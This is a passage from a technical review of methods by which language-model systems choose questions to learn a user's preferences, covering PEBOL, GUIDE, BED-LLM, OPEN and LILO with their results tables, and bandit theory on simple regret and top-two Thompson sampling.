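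For each collection, they simulated 100 users, each wanting one particular item. GPT-3.5 played each user, reading the description of the wanted item and answering every question with yes or no.

Austin and colleagues compared PEBOL with two language models working alone, GPT-3.5 and Google's Gemini-Pro. On every turn, each model received all 100 item descriptions and the conversation so far, and generated a new question. The researchers used a separate prompt to get a ranked list of ten items. They limited the test to 100 items because more descriptions would not have fit in the models' prompts.

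The table gives the mean reciprocal rank after ten questions, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets. Random guessing would score about 0.03.

| Method | Yelp | MovieLens | Recipe-MPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| PEBOL, Thompson sampling | 0.27 (0.20–0.34) | 0.18 (0.11–0.24) | 0.13 (0.07–0.19) |
| PEBOL, maximum variance | 0.26 (0.18–0.33) | 0.14 (0.08–0.20) | 0.16 (0.10–0.22) |
| PEBOL, UCB | 0.23 (0.16–0.30) | 0.13 (0.07–0.19) | 0.17 (0.11–0.24) |
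| PEBOL, greedy | 0.22 (0.16–0.29) | 0.13 (0.07–0.19) | 0.17 (0.11–0.24) |
| PEBOL, random item | 0.21 (0.15–0.28) | 0.14 (0.09–0.20) | 0.07 (0.02–0.11) |
| Gemini-Pro alone | 0.17 (0.12–0.23) | 0.15 (0.09–0.20) | 0.16 (0.10–0.21) |
| GPT-3.5 alone | 0.12 (0.06–0.17) | 0.09 (0.04–0.15) | 0.11 (0.06–0.17) |

UCB and the greedy rule score nearly the same, as their formulas imply, and never differ by more than 0.02 on any of the ten turns in any collection. The small differences could come from ties, randomness in the language model's wording, or the temperature, which Austin and colleagues set separately for each rule.

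The 0.27 and 0.17 in the abstract are the scores of PEBOL's best rule and the better language model on the collection where PEBOL did best. On MovieLens, Gemini-Pro alone beat every version of PEBOL except Thompson sampling, and on Recipe-MPR it was only 0.01 behind the best version. PEBOL used GPT-3.5 to write its questions, which is a weaker model than Gemini-Pro. Austin and colleagues expect that a newer model would improve PEBOL too, but they lacked the resources to test this.

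The rules scored similarly at first. After five questions on Yelp, picking the item at random scored 0.17 and the other four rules scored 0.14. Thompson sampling led only from the seventh question onward.

### Leaving out the history, rounding the scores and adding noise

Three further tests changed one part of the setup at a time. In the first, Austin and colleagues stopped telling GPT-3.5 which aspects it had already used:

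| Score after ten questions | With history | Without history |
|---|---|---|
| Thompson sampling, Yelp | 0.27 | 0.16 |
| Thompson sampling, MovieLens | 0.18 | 0.14 |
| Thompson sampling, Recipe-MPR | 0.13 | 0.09 |
| UCB, Yelp | 0.23 | 0.19 |
| UCB, MovieLens | 0.13 | 0.06 |
| UCB, Recipe-MPR | 0.17 | 0.10 |

Most of these losses are at least as large as the gaps between the rules in the main experiment. Without the history, UCB barely improved on MovieLens after the fourth question. This is probably because UCB, like the greedy rule, stays with the leading film, so GPT-3.5 extracts the same prominent aspect each time. The update counts the repeated answer as new evidence, which keeps that film in the lead. Thompson sampling kept improving because it moves between films.

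The second test rounded each entailment score to 0 or 1. This usually made the results worse, and on Yelp it made them much worse for most rules. Greedy and UCB stayed at 0.10 from the fifth question to the tenth, while Thompson sampling rose to 0.24. The confidence intervals are 0.17 to 0.31 for Thompson sampling and 0.06 to 0.13 for UCB, so this is the clearest advantage for Thompson sampling in the paper.

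Rounding probably hurts the greedy rule because it produces many ties. After four questions, the 100 restaurants share only five possible beliefs. A greedy system can stay with one of several equally good restaurants, whereas Thompson sampling moves among them. With unrounded scores, small differences between restaurants break the ties, so exploration helps much less. Thompson sampling's advantage was also specific to Yelp. On MovieLens, it beat the best other rule by only 0.01 with rounded scores, and on Recipe-MPR it was slightly behind UCB and greedy.

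The third test replaced some of the user's answers with random ones. When a quarter of the answers were random, about one in eight was wrong, since a random yes or no is right half the time. On Yelp, Thompson sampling's score fell from 0.27 to 0.14, and all five rules ended between 0.13 and 0.14. GPT-3.5 and Gemini-Pro alone fell to 0.08 and 0.09. On MovieLens, Thompson sampling went from the best of the five rules to the worst, at 0.07. On Recipe-MPR, maximum variance scored 0.15, UCB and greedy each scored 0.13, the same as Gemini-Pro alone, and Thompson sampling scored 0.06.

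With half the answers random, all the methods scored between 0.02 and 0.12 on all three collections. PEBOL's update has no term for careless answers and gives them full weight.

### How much comes from the belief and how much from the rule

The version of PEBOL that picks items at random helps separate the effect of the item-choosing strategy from that of the rest of the system, because it has the same belief, scoring model and question writer as the other versions. It scored 0.09 higher than GPT-3.5 alone on Yelp and 0.05 higher on MovieLens, but 0.04 lower on Recipe-MPR. So scoring every item against every answer was useful on two of the three collections, even without a strategy for choosing what to ask about.

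*BED-LLM* (2025) suggests why an explicit belief helps. It reports that a language model prompted with the conversation so far often doesn't properly account for earlier answers, so its beliefs contradict what the user has said. PEBOL's sums retain every answer. The experiment doesn't fully isolate the effect of the belief, though, because PEBOL also writes questions and produces the final ranking differently from the language models alone.

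The choice of rule has a smaller and less clear effect. Averaged over the three collections, the scores were 0.19 for both Thompson sampling and maximum variance, 0.18 for UCB, 0.17 for greedy and 0.14 for random items. Gemini-Pro alone averaged 0.16. Using a rule appears to be better than picking items at random, mainly because of the results on Recipe-MPR. There, a random dish supplies aspects such as "alfredo sauce", which few other dishes share, so the user usually answers no, which rules out few dishes.

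The results don't show which of the four rules is best. Thompson sampling was first on two collections and last on the third. With 100 users per test, the intervals are about 0.13 wide, and most of the differences between rules are under 0.05. A gap of 0.04 would be statistically significant with roughly 600 simulated users per rule if each rule had a separate group of users, or with fewer if the rules were compared user by user on the same wanted items.

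The results also can't show whether UCB is a good rule for this kind of system, because PEBOL never tested a UCB that differed from greedy. By contrast, in the key-phrase system of Yang and colleagues, the uncertainty of the beliefs varied from phrase to phrase, and UCB was the most reliable rule.

Austin and colleagues tried three temperatures and reported each rule at the one that worked best for it on most of the collections. They chose the temperatures using the same results they reported, so the scores are probably a little higher than they would be in use. Part of the difference between two rules' scores may also come from a difference in temperature.

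The simulated users matter more because each one's tastes consist of a single description, which the scoring model also reads when it judges the answers. The task is therefore similar to guessing a hidden text with yes-or-no questions. A real diner may like both bakeries and taco stands, want something that no description mentions, or say "it depends". Austin and colleagues name the lack of real users as a limitation and call for studies with people.

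The test was also small and used models from 2023. The language models working alone could handle only about 100 short descriptions, so the comparison doesn't cover the large catalogues where a separate belief model would be most useful.

### Later models and later systems

In *GUIDE*, Tiwari, Jabarian and colleagues (2026) rebuilt PEBOL with a newer language model, GPT-5.4-mini. In their version the same model finds the aspect, writes the question and estimates how well each item fits the answer, so there is no separate entailment model. The items were 75 investment portfolios. Claude Sonnet 5 played five kinds of investor, such as a cautious retiree and a young person with a high tolerance for risk. Tiwari and colleagues ran 50 conversations of 15 questions each for every combination of investor and method.

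They compared PEBOL with OPEN, the 2024 method of Handa and colleagues, and with GUIDE, their own system. GUIDE estimates how much weight the investor gives to each of several dimensions, such as risk or income, and calculates the utility of every portfolio from those weights. One stripped-down version of GUIDE asked only comparison questions and used no information from earlier investors. The table shows the average regret of the recommended portfolio.

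| Questions asked | PEBOL | OPEN | GUIDE, stripped down | GUIDE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.651 | 0.678 | 0.442 | 0.278 |
| 5 | 0.461 | 0.560 | 0.233 | 0.038 |
| 10 | 0.392 | 0.457 | 0.077 | 0.071 |
| 15 | 0.348 | 0.455 | 0.077 | 0.081 |

PEBOL learned steadily and stayed ahead of OPEN throughout, but it ended with more than four times the regret of either version of GUIDE, so a newer language model didn't make up for the weaknesses of its belief model. The stripped-down GUIDE had no better prior information than PEBOL, so its advantage probably comes from the weights. One answer about risk changes its estimate of the investor's attitude to risk, which changes the estimated utility of every portfolio.

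However, the test suits GUIDE, because the simulated investors' hidden utilities are weighted sums of portfolio features, as GUIDE assumes. A portfolio is also mostly a set of numbers, while PEBOL was designed for items with prose descriptions. PEBOL removed about 10% of its initial regret per question with the risk-tolerant young investor, but only 2% to 3% with the other four. Those four want a balance of several things or limits on some of them, which is hard to express in answers to yes-or-no questions about single aspects. Tiwari and colleagues report results for only one version of PEBOL, so their experiment doesn't compare acquisition rules.

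Korikov and Sanner, who co-wrote the PEBOL paper, also worked on a system that replaces the separate beliefs with a Gaussian process. *Bayesian Active Learning with Gaussian Processes Guided by LLM Relevance Scoring* (Kim, Korikov and colleagues, 2026) applies it to search, where a language model judges how relevant each passage is to a query but can judge only 50 passages. The Gaussian process uses each judgment to update its estimates for passages with similar content. This makes the system more certain about passages similar to those already judged than about others, so UCB can make different choices from greedy.

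The first 25 judgments in their test went to the passages that an ordinary search ranked highest, and a rule chose the other 25. The score was NDCG@10, which measures how good the top ten results are on a scale up to 100:

| Collection | Random passage | Thompson sampling | UCB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covid | 76.0 | 75.8 | 77.2 |
| NFCorpus | 37.5 | 37.7 | 38.4 |
| Robust04 | 50.2 | 50.4 | 57.3 |
| TravelDest | 44.7 | 42.4 | 51.0 |

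In Kim and colleagues' test, UCB, expected improvement and probability of improvement (which picks the passage most likely to beat the best one so far) differed little. Thompson sampling was 7 to 9 points behind UCB on Robust04 and TravelDest, and no better than random choice, although Kim and colleagues describe the differences between the Bayesian rules as minor. The Thompson sampling result is nearly the opposite of PEBOL's result on Yelp. The test has no user who answers questions, so it shows how the rules behave with a shared belief, not how they would do in a conversation.

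A system that starts with data on other people also provides evidence that the belief matters more than the rule. In *Cold-Start Personalization via Bayesian Adaptive Questioning*, Bose, Li and colleagues (2026) studied what people want from a chatbot's answers. Their system asks five questions, then predicts the person's other preferences from patterns learned from other users. For example, people who want detailed explanations often want worked examples too. Bose and colleagues found that these patterns produced most of the improvement, and that choosing the questions adaptively saved about one question per conversation. PEBOL has no such patterns because it starts every user from the same flat belief.

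## Other ways of choosing questions in natural language

In PEBOL, an acquisition rule picks the item and the language model only writes a question about it. Other systems let the model choose every question, or have it propose several and calculate which question's answer would be most informative. LILO lets the user write freely and turns the messages into a belief.

### Questions the language model chooses alone

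A language model can choose its own questions, without an explicit belief or acquisition rule, if the prompt contains the conversation so far and an instruction to ask something informative. In *BED-LLM*, Choudhury and colleagues tested this on the game 20 Questions, in which the model must identify a hidden animal, celebrity or thing. GPT-4o succeeded in 45% of games about animals, 45% about celebrities and 34% about things. When the prompt told it to reason before each question, the rates rose to 62%, 63% and 49%.

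This is partly because a model working from the conversation alone can contradict earlier answers, as noted in the previous section. After being told that the person was male and associated with civil rights, GPT-4o-mini included Angela Davis and Rosa Parks in its list of 15 candidates. Prompting alone did better on film tastes, where a question can be useful without ruling anything out.

The most recent evidence is more favourable to unaided models. Tiwari and colleagues had GPT-5.4 mini and Claude Opus 4.7 interview the simulated investors from the previous section, using either open questions or comparisons. GUIDE reached its lowest regret sooner than the unaided models with the risk-tolerant young investor and the cautious retiree. They describe GUIDE only as competitive with the other three investors. GUIDE also uses Claude Opus 4.7 for its language tasks, so its lead over that model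 comes from the structure GUIDE adds. Both models have stronger successors, which may need this structure less.

Different models also choose different questions. *On Open-Ended Information Seeking for Information Elicitation Agents* (De Lima and Yang, 2026) gave 11 models with downloadable weights the same short arguments on controversial topics and measured how strongly each model judged them worth pursuing for a given objective. Correlations between two models' scores were mostly between 0.2 and 0.6. In simulated interviews of 100 steps, each model repeatedly chose which of seven possible views to ask about. Phi-4-mini covered 23 topics on average and Qwen2.5-14B covered 45, compared with 33 for random choice. A developer who swaps one model for another can therefore get a very different interview from the same instructions.

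Including the conversation history in the prompt did not reliably stop the models from repeating themselves. Even with the history, Qwen2.5-14B gave an average score of 0.89 to views that closely resembled one the person had already confirmed. The score fell to 0.26 when the prompt also stated that repeated information was less valuable. The smaller Qwen2.5-7B gave such views 0.96 even with that statement in the prompt. PEBOL's prompt lists the aspects already used and also requests a new one, so it doesn't rely on the history alone. De Lima and Yang did not measure whether any model's choices led to a better result for the person.

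### Training a model to ask

Montazeralghaem, Boutilier and colleagues (2025), in *Asking Clarifying Questions for Preference Elicitation With Large Language Models*, trained a model on artificial interviews about films:

1. They start from a written profile of a user's tastes. Gemini 2.0 turns it into a list and orders the entries from general, such as genre, to specific, such as a favourite director.
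2. Gemini writes questions that would reveal the entries.
3. The system deletes the entries one question at a time, starting with the most specific. Each deletion gives a training example, in which the input is what remains of the profile and the target is the question that would recover the deleted part.
4. Gemma 7B, a smaller model, learns from these examples to ask the next question from a partial profile.

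A simulated user then answered up to ten questions, and the researchers compared the reconstructed profile with the true one using ROUGE and BLEU, which score the overlap in wording between texts from 0 to 1. Training raised ROUGE from 0.40 to 0.68 and BLEU from 0.28 to 0.49. The trained model asked about genre and era early, then directors and visual style, and special effects and humour late in the conversation.

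These scores don't measure whether the user would like the recommended films. The simulated user in this comparison was another copy of Gemma, trained on data from the same process, so it suited the questioner better than a real person would. The training teaches the model to move generally from broad questions to narrow ones, but the model never calculates whether the next broad question would distinguish this user from others, which is what information gain measures.

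### Predicting the answer before asking

Thompson sampling and UCB need only a belief about how much the user likes each item. In PEBOL, they pick a restaurant before the system has a question to ask. Information gain scores the questions themselves, so the system needs a list of candidate questions, a set of possible users, and a prediction of how each user would answer each question.

Suppose the belief consists of four equally likely diners, two of whom love seafood. The information gain is the difference between the two entropies:

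| Question | Chance of a yes from each diner | Entropy of the answer | Entropy if the diner were known | Information gain (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do you like seafood? | 95%, 95%, 5%, 5% | 1.00 | 0.29 | 0.71 |
| Do you like friendly service? | 95% for all four | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0 |
| Do you prefer an aisle seat on a plane? | 50% for all four | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |

The question about planes is as hard to predict as the one about seafood, but its answer gives no information about the user's taste in restaurants. A system that chose questions by the entropy of the answer alone would rate the two equally. Choudhury and colleagues point out that several earlier systems chose questions this way, because they assumed that each possible user would always give the same answer to a question. Subtracting the second entropy requires no further predictions.

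The work of choosing a question by information gain grows with the number of candidate questions times the number of possible users. In its film test, BED-LLM compares 8 questions and aims for at least 5 possible users, which gives 40 or more predicted answers per turn, each from a full-size language model. PEBOL needs almost no computation to choose an item. It does most of its computation after the answer, when it scores 100 restaurants against one phrase. To choose among eight aspects by information gain, PEBOL would have to score all 100 restaurants against each aspect, or 800 scores per question. Those scores would show whether "bakery" fitted 3 restaurants or 30 before PEBOL asked about it.

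An equivalent formula works in the other direction. For each possible answer, the system predicts the user's tastes and measures how uncertain they remain. This is harder when the answer is one of a few options and the tastes are a paragraph of text, because the probability of a paragraph depends heavily on its wording. In 100 animal-guessing games with Qwen2.5-72B, this method took 41 hours and identified 68% of the animals. Predicting answers from candidate animals took two and a half hours and identified 95%.

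### OPEN and the choice of features

The predictions take much less computation if a formula makes them. *Bayesian Preference Elicitation with Language Models* (Handa, Gal and colleagues, 2024) does this with a method called OPEN. GPT-4 names ten features that matter in the domain, and the system keeps a belief about how much the user values each one. It considers comparison questions in which each option has two features, and predicts the answers with the logistic form. It picks the question with the highest information gain, and GPT-4 puts it into words. Handa and colleagues compared OPEN with GPT-4 choosing its own open-ended or comparison questions.

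A weakness of OPEN is that its features come from a language model's general idea of the domain, and Tiwari and colleagues object that these features may not predict real decisions. Their stripped-down version of GUIDE partly tests this objection. Like OPEN, it asks only comparisons chosen by information gain and adds up weighted features, but it takes those features from measured data about the portfolios. Its final regret was about a sixth of OPEN's, and most of that gap probably comes from the features.

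A good set of features can still be incomplete. With the investor who cared about sustainability, the stripped-down GUIDE reduced regret by only 1.1% of its initial value per question, compared with 3.7% for OPEN. A version that could add new dimensions during the conversation reduced it by 24.4%.

### BED-LLM: possible users written as text

BED-LLM avoids a fixed list of features by making the language model supply both the possible users and their answers. For films, each possible user is a paragraph describing someone's tastes:

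1. The language model writes several different profiles that could fit the conversation so far.
2. For each profile, it checks how likely the user's earlier answers would be. The system discards the profile if any answer has a probability below 0.2, and gives the remaining ones equal weight. Profiles that survive one turn stay for the next.
3. The model proposes eight multiple-choice questions, each with four answers and "none of the above".
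4. It predicts how each profile would answer each question, and the system asks the question with the highest information gain.

Choudhury and colleagues had OpenAI's o3 write 200 test profiles from the ratings of real MovieLens users, and a language model played each user. After each of five questions, the system recommended ten films, and the simulated user rated them from 1 to 5. BED-LLM's recommendations had higher average ratings than those from prompting alone or from choosing questions by entropy. Choosing questions by entropy did no better than prompting alone. BED-LLM's advantage was clearest when the questioner and the simulated user were different kinds of model, which is closer to a conversation with a person.

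The results for films appear only in charts, but the 20 Questions test has exact numbers. This table shows the share of games that Qwen2.5-72B won under different methods, and the total running time for the 100 animal games:

| Method of choosing questions | Animals | Celebrities | Things | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt alone | 45% | 32% | 32% | 26 min |
| Prompt with reasoning first | 51% | 48% | 46% | 35 min |
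| Model picks from the candidate questions | 61% | 39% | 40% | 45 min |
| Entropy of the answer | 85% | 59% | 51% | 2 h 46 min |
| Information gain, no check against earlier answers | 46% | 26% | 24% | 3 h 11 min |
| BED-LLM | 95% | 84% | 62% | 2 h 29 min |

BED-LLM took nearly six times as long as prompting alone. Calculating the information gain clearly worked better than letting the model pick from the same candidates. But without the check against earlier answers, it did no better than a plain prompt, so choosing questions by information gain helped only when the belief was sound.

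The method suits guessing a hidden animal better than learning a person's taste in films, because most questions about an animal have a clear answer. The film test also aimed for only 5 hypotheses, whereas in one game of 20 Questions the ranking of candidate questions settled by the time the system had 10. The language model writes the list of recommendations from memory instead of searching a catalogue, so the computation doesn't grow with the number of films, but the system can recommend only films the model learned about in training.

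### GUIDE: different question types on one scale

Investors may find it easier to say "nothing above 40% risk" than to compare portfolios. GUIDE can use both kinds of answer because it predicts them from the same belief, a set of 200 possible investors who each have different weights on GUIDE's dimensions. Each answer raises the probability of the investors who would be likely to give it.

In its main phase, GUIDE compares three types of question by information gain: a choice between two portfolios, a question about which of two dimensions matters more, and a question about a firm rule. It measures uncertainty as the entropy of the investor's ranking of the portfolios. Suppose there are three portfolios and four equally likely types of investor. Two rank the portfolios A, B, C, one ranks them B, A, C, and one ranks them B, C, A. The entropy is then 1.5 bits. If answers contain no errors,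 "A or B?" reduces it by 1 bit on average, "A or C?" by 0.81 and "B or C?" by 0.

Suppose the investor picks B over A. Two rankings remain, and asking "A or C?" would provide a full bit of information by separating them, although the system would recommend B either way. Scoring questions by information about the ranking is closer to the decision than scoring them by information about the weights, but it still gives a positive score to some questions whose answers can't change the recommendation.

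GUIDE also accepts free text. A language model scores how strongly each message supports each dimension, and the system uses these scores to update the same belief. A message can also suggest a new dimension. The system looks for new dimensions in an opening phase of at least two turns, before the comparisons begin.

GUIDE compares question types by expected information gain, but some types rarely achieve the large gains predicted for them. It therefore lowers the score of a type that has recently failed to reduce uncertainty. If one type dominates while learning stalls, the system switches to another.

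Tiwari and colleagues tested whether the variety helps by running a version with the opening phase and the data on earlier investors, but only comparison questions afterwards. The average regret was:

| Questions asked | Comparisons only after the opening phase | All question types |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.279 | 0.278 |
| 3 | 0.082 | 0.071 |
| 5 | 0.042 | 0.038 |
| 8 | 0.025 | 0.056 |
| 10 | 0.026 | 0.071 |
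| 15 | 0.027 | 0.081 |

The full system was slightly better for the first five questions and then got worse, while the simpler version kept its gains. Tiwari and colleagues suggest that late in the conversation, a question type the system hasn't used for a while can look informative, but asking it can make an already good belief worse. In normal use, GUIDE would stop asking questions before that point.

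Without the opening phase, data on earlier investors made almost no difference. Regret after one question was 0.444 with the data and 0.442 without it. The opening phase therefore seems to matter more than the variety of questions. No version had the opening phase without the data, so the phase's separate effect is unknown.

### LILO: turning messages into comparisons

A diner might write, "Somewhere quiet and not too expensive, and I don't care about the view." This one message says how the diner would choose between many pairs of restaurants. Kobalczyk, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *LILO*, use this property for problems with adjustable settings, such as the dimensions of a car's frame or the temperature and humidity of a room. Each round has four steps:

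1. An acquisition rule picks a batch of settings, and the system observes the results. The first batch is random.
2. A language model asks the user questions about their goals or the results, and the user replies in free text.
3. The model reads all the replies so far and judges which result the user would prefer in up to 64 pairs.
4. A Gaussian process learns from these judgments as if they were the user's own comparisons, with some allowance for error.

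LILO reverses the roles in BED-LLM. Its acquisition rule chooses what to try, and the language model chooses what to ask, without scoring its questions. Any standard acquisition rule works because the belief is an ordinary Gaussian process. The main tests used a form of expected improvement.

Kobalczyk and colleagues compared LILO with the same kind of optimization using only comparisons, and with a version that saw exact utilities. All the users were simulated. In each round, the system tried as many designs as there were settings, and the user answered two questions, made two comparisons or revealed two utilities. The table shows the best utility found on three versions of an artificial problem with eight settings, where the maximum possible score is 1:

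| What the user values | LILO, round 2 | Comparisons, round 2 | LILO, round 8 | Comparisons, round 8 | Exact utilities, round 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closeness to an ideal result | 0.42 | 0.31 | 0.69 | 0.50 | 0.54 |
| Reaching a threshold on each measure | 0.77 | 0.68 | 0.86 | 0.83 | 0.86 |
| Smooth improvement on each measure | 0.66 | 0.63 | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.76 |

LILO's early lead was large on the first problem and modest on the others. Across all ten problems in the main test, one message per round could do better than 8 to 16 comparisons, especially at the start. Over 16 rounds, the other methods caught up with LILO and sometimes overtook it. A language model that chose the settings by itself often began well but barely improved, so the Gaussian process was useful.

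The comparison favours messages in one respect. The simulated user had a description of the true utility function and the exact utility of every result, so its messages were accurate and consistent. The language model's judgments agreed with the true preferences about 85% of the time in the first round and over 90% later. Real users may not know what they want well enough to write such a message, and writing one takes more effort than choosing between two options. Kobalczyk and colleagues acknowledge that the effort of the two is hard to compare.

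### Direct comparisons between the families

The test of Tiwari and colleagues appears to be the only one that runs a system from each family on the same conversational task. It compares OPEN, which uses information gain, with PEBOL, which was designed for rules such as Thompson sampling and UCB. Tiwari and colleagues don't say which rule their version of PEBOL used. This table shows the share of the initial regret that each method removed per question, up to its best point:

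| Investor | OPEN | PEBOL | GUIDE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Young, risk-tolerant | 3.6% | 9.9% | 31.6% |
| Mid-career, balanced | 2.3% | 2.2% | 24.6% |
| Cautious retiree | 3.2% | 3.0% | 11.2% |
| Sustainability-minded | 3.7% | 2.8% | 24.8% |
| Globally diversified | 6.9% | 2.4% | 12.8% |

OPEN was faster with four of the five investors, though only slightly with two of them. But PEBOL had the lower average regret throughout, as the previous section showed. The two measures can rank the methods differently because the rate doesn't count anything that happens after a method's best point. For instance, OPEN's average regret rose from 0.541 after three questions to 0.560 after five.

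Neither measure gives much evidence about the rules, because OPEN asks comparison questions about features while PEBOL asks yes-or-no questions about aspects, and the two also model beliefs differently. GUIDE and OPEN share a basic rule, but their results differ more than those of OPEN and PEBOL.

Kobalczyk and colleagues kept the belief fixed while changing the rule, though not for choosing questions in natural language. Expected improvement and UCB did better overall than Thompson sampling at choosing which settings to try, and UCB also did better than Thompson sampling in the search experiment of Kim and colleagues. Kobalczyk and colleagues separately tested rules for choosing which pairs the user should compare. After eight rounds, the average score was 0.844 with qEUBO (a value-of-information rule), 0.836 with information gain and 0.828 with random pairs. The standard errors were about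 0.012, so the test doesn't show that any of the three is better than the others.

No study appears to have compared information gain with Thompson sampling or UCB as rules for choosing questions while keeping the belief and the language model the same. PEBOL would be convenient for this comparison because its scores already provide the predicted answers that information gain requires.

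## One good recommendation at the end: goals and stopping rules

Thompson sampling and the upper confidence bound are designed to keep cumulative regret low, which suits problems where the result of every trial matters. In an interview about restaurants, only the final recommendation matters, so the goal is low simple regret. The two goals conflict in the long run, but it is less clear how much they conflict over ten questions.

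### How low cumulative regret limits the recommendation

Bubeck and colleagues proved that the better a method's guarantee on cumulative regret, the worse its simple regret can be. *Regret Analysis of Stochastic and Nonstochastic Multi-armed Bandit Problems* (2012) gives a lower bound on simple regret of e^(−C × cumulative regret), where C depends on the items. UCB's cumulative regret grows logarithmically, the slowest rate possible, so its simple regret can fall no faster than a power of 1/n after n questions. Asking about every item equally often leads to far higher cumulative regret, but simple regret falls exponentially.

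The cause is bad luck early on. Suppose the diner would say yes to the best restaurant 80% of the time, but the first few answers happen to be noes. A system with low cumulative regret has to avoid items that look bad, so in n questions it may ask about this restaurant only about ln n times. The chance that all those answers are noes is 0.2^(ln n). If the system asked about K restaurants equally often, the chance would be 0.2^(n/K), which is eventually much smaller. With 20 restaurants, equal questioning has the smaller chance after 90 questions, and with 100 restaurants after about 650.

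### When one item is the clear favourite

Russo (2016), in *Simple Bayesian Algorithms for Best-Arm Identification*, points out that once one item has a 95% chance of being the best, Thompson sampling takes a long time to reach 99% confidence, because it asks about other items only once in about 20 questions. If the closest rival has a 4% chance and the probabilities hardly change, the system has only a one in three chance of asking about that rival in ten questions.

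Russo measured the delay on five items with true utilities of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5, using yes-or-no answers and flat priors. Thompson sampling reached low levels of confidence as fast as Russo's alternative, but it needed over 60% more questions to reach 95% confidence and over 250% more to reach 99%.

### Top-two Thompson sampling

The alternative limits how often the system can ask about its favourite:

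1. The system makes a Thompson draw, and the best item in that draw becomes the leader.
2. It flips a coin that comes up heads with probability β, usually one half. On heads, it asks about the leader.
3. On tails, it repeats the draw until a different item comes out best, and asks about that item, the challenger.
4. It updates the belief and starts again.

With β at one half and three items left, the rule divides its questions like this:

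| Chance of being the best item | Share of questions, Thompson sampling | Share of questions, top-two |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 95% | 50% |
| 4% | 4% | 40% |
| 1% | 1% | 10% |

The challengers share the other half of the questions roughly in proportion to their chances of being the best. In Russo's test, the top-two rules needed fewer than half as many questions to reach the same confidence as asking about every option equally often.

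Russo also proved that under top-two Thompson sampling, the probability that the belief gives to any item but the true best being best shrinks like e^(−Γn) after n questions. No method can exceed a certain Γ, which depends on the true utilities. The top-two rule reaches this limit with the right β. With β at one half, its Γ is at least half the limit, so in the long run it needs at most twice as many questions as the best possible method. Under plain Thompson sampling and expected improvement, the probability falls only like a power of 1/n. Jourdan, Degenne and colleagues (2022), in *Top Two Algorithms Revisited*, extended the theory to any bounded answers and showed that the leader can be the item with the best average so far.

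The guarantee assumes that the system can ask about the same item many times and get independent answers. This holds for a web page tested on thousands of visitors, but asking a diner again about a restaurant they have just said yes to does not give an independent answer. The theorem is therefore of limited use for an interview with one person.

### Best-arm identification with preference questions

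Russo's problem, known as best-arm identification, has two versions. In the fixed-budget version, the system has a set number of questions and tries to minimize the chance of a wrong choice. In the fixed-confidence version, it can ask any number of questions but must reach a set confidence in its choice, say 99%, before it stops.

For fixed confidence, Garivier and Kaufmann (2016) found the minimum number of questions any method needs as the allowed error rate δ shrinks. This minimum is about ln(1/δ) divided by a rate that measures how much evidence an average question gives against the most plausible wrong conclusion. Their method, Track-and-Stop, repeatedly estimates the best way to divide up the questions and follows that estimate. *Optimal Top-k Identification from Pairwise Comparisons* (Goldberger and Rudi, 2026) presents the first method that reaches this minimum for comparison questions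 when answers depend on hidden utilities. It can find the single best item or the best few.

This version suits leaderboards better than interviews because it can need thousands of comparisons when two options are close. By the formula, if a diner picks the better of two restaurants 90% of the time, reaching 99% confidence takes about 13 comparisons. If the diner picks the better one 52.5% of the time, it takes about 3,700.

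In a later paper on small budgets, *Selecting the Best Few with Human Evaluators*, Goldberger and Rudi (2026) note that fixed-confidence methods need far more evaluations than people can supply. They also cite work showing that when the budget is small, allocations derived for very large budgets can do worse than asking about every item equally often. Their method starts with thumbs-up ratings to sort the good items from the bad, because a random pair compared early on may contain none of the best items. It then shifts to comparisons to separate the close contenders.

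They score a method by expected opportunity cost, which is simple regret averaged over the belief, rather than by the probability of naming the exact best item, which treats a near miss the same as a very bad choice. For most of the interview, their method chooses the question that most reduces uncertainty about items near the cutoff between chosen and not chosen. In the last few rounds it switches to one-step expected value of information (EVOI), because looking only one question ahead does little harm when few questions remain. In simulations, the combination beat the few existing methods they could compare it with.

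They also report mistakenly using a rule that rewards any drop in uncertainty. A rating partly measures how generous the person is, and learning this narrows the belief about every item without helping to rank them. Such a rule therefore chooses too many rating questions.

### Ten questions

Thompson sampling picks the leader's rival too rarely only when one item is already clearly ahead, which seldom happens in a short interview over a long list. In the earlier example of 100 restaurants after eight answers, Thompson sampling picked the leader for only 15% of its questions, and top-two Thompson sampling would pick it for 14%. Switching to the top-two rule therefore changes almost nothing at this stage, where the greater danger is that both rules spread their questions over too many items.

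Bubeck and colleagues treat their theorem as a statement about the long run. With very many questions, equal questioning does better. With a moderate number, UCB does better, particularly when there are many items. With few questions, little can be said in general. In their two simulations with 20 items, UCB did better at moderate numbers of questions, and the simulations did not run long enough to show equal questioning overtaking it. They also found that a larger exploration bonus improves the bound on UCB's simple regret but worsens the bound on its cumulative regret. A designer who cares only about the final recommendation therefore has a reason to set the bonus higher than someone minimizing cumulative regret would.

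Related items weaken the objection further, because a question about the favourite also tells the system about similar items. But they weaken the top-two repair too. Suppose two Thai restaurants are alike except that one is a little spicier. In the linear model, give them the features (1, 0) and (1, 0.3), where the second number is spiciness, and let each taste weight and the answer noise have variance 1. The system needs to know the gap between their utilities:

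- Asking about the first restaurant doesn't reduce the variance of the gap at all.
- Asking about the second reduces it by 4%.
- Asking about spicy food in general, (0, 1), reduces it by half.

Top-two sampling asks only about the leader or a challenger, so it would miss the best question. For items with no features in common, however, the direct comparison is the natural choice. *Adaptive pairwise preference elicitation for decision support* (Calvo Pascual and Mazurek, 2026) proves that when each item has its own separate utility, comparing two items directly reduces uncertainty about the difference in their utilities more than any other single comparison.

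Equal questioning also keeps asking about things the person has clearly rejected, which is tiresome and adds little information. *Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time* (2024) suggests a way to learn more from such questions. In its model of decision-making, a person picks the better of two options 98% of the time when the gap between them is 2, and almost always when it is 4, so the choices alone barely distinguish the two gaps. But decisions take about twice as long with the smaller gap, so the system can estimate the gap from the response time. The paper treats the interview as best-arm identification with a fixed budget of the person's time instead of a fixed number of questions. In simulations based on three sets of real choices, using response times reduced mistakes in the final choice. The method needs a person who is paying attention, since a diner who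 pauses to answer the phone would look undecided.

### When the person also lives with each question

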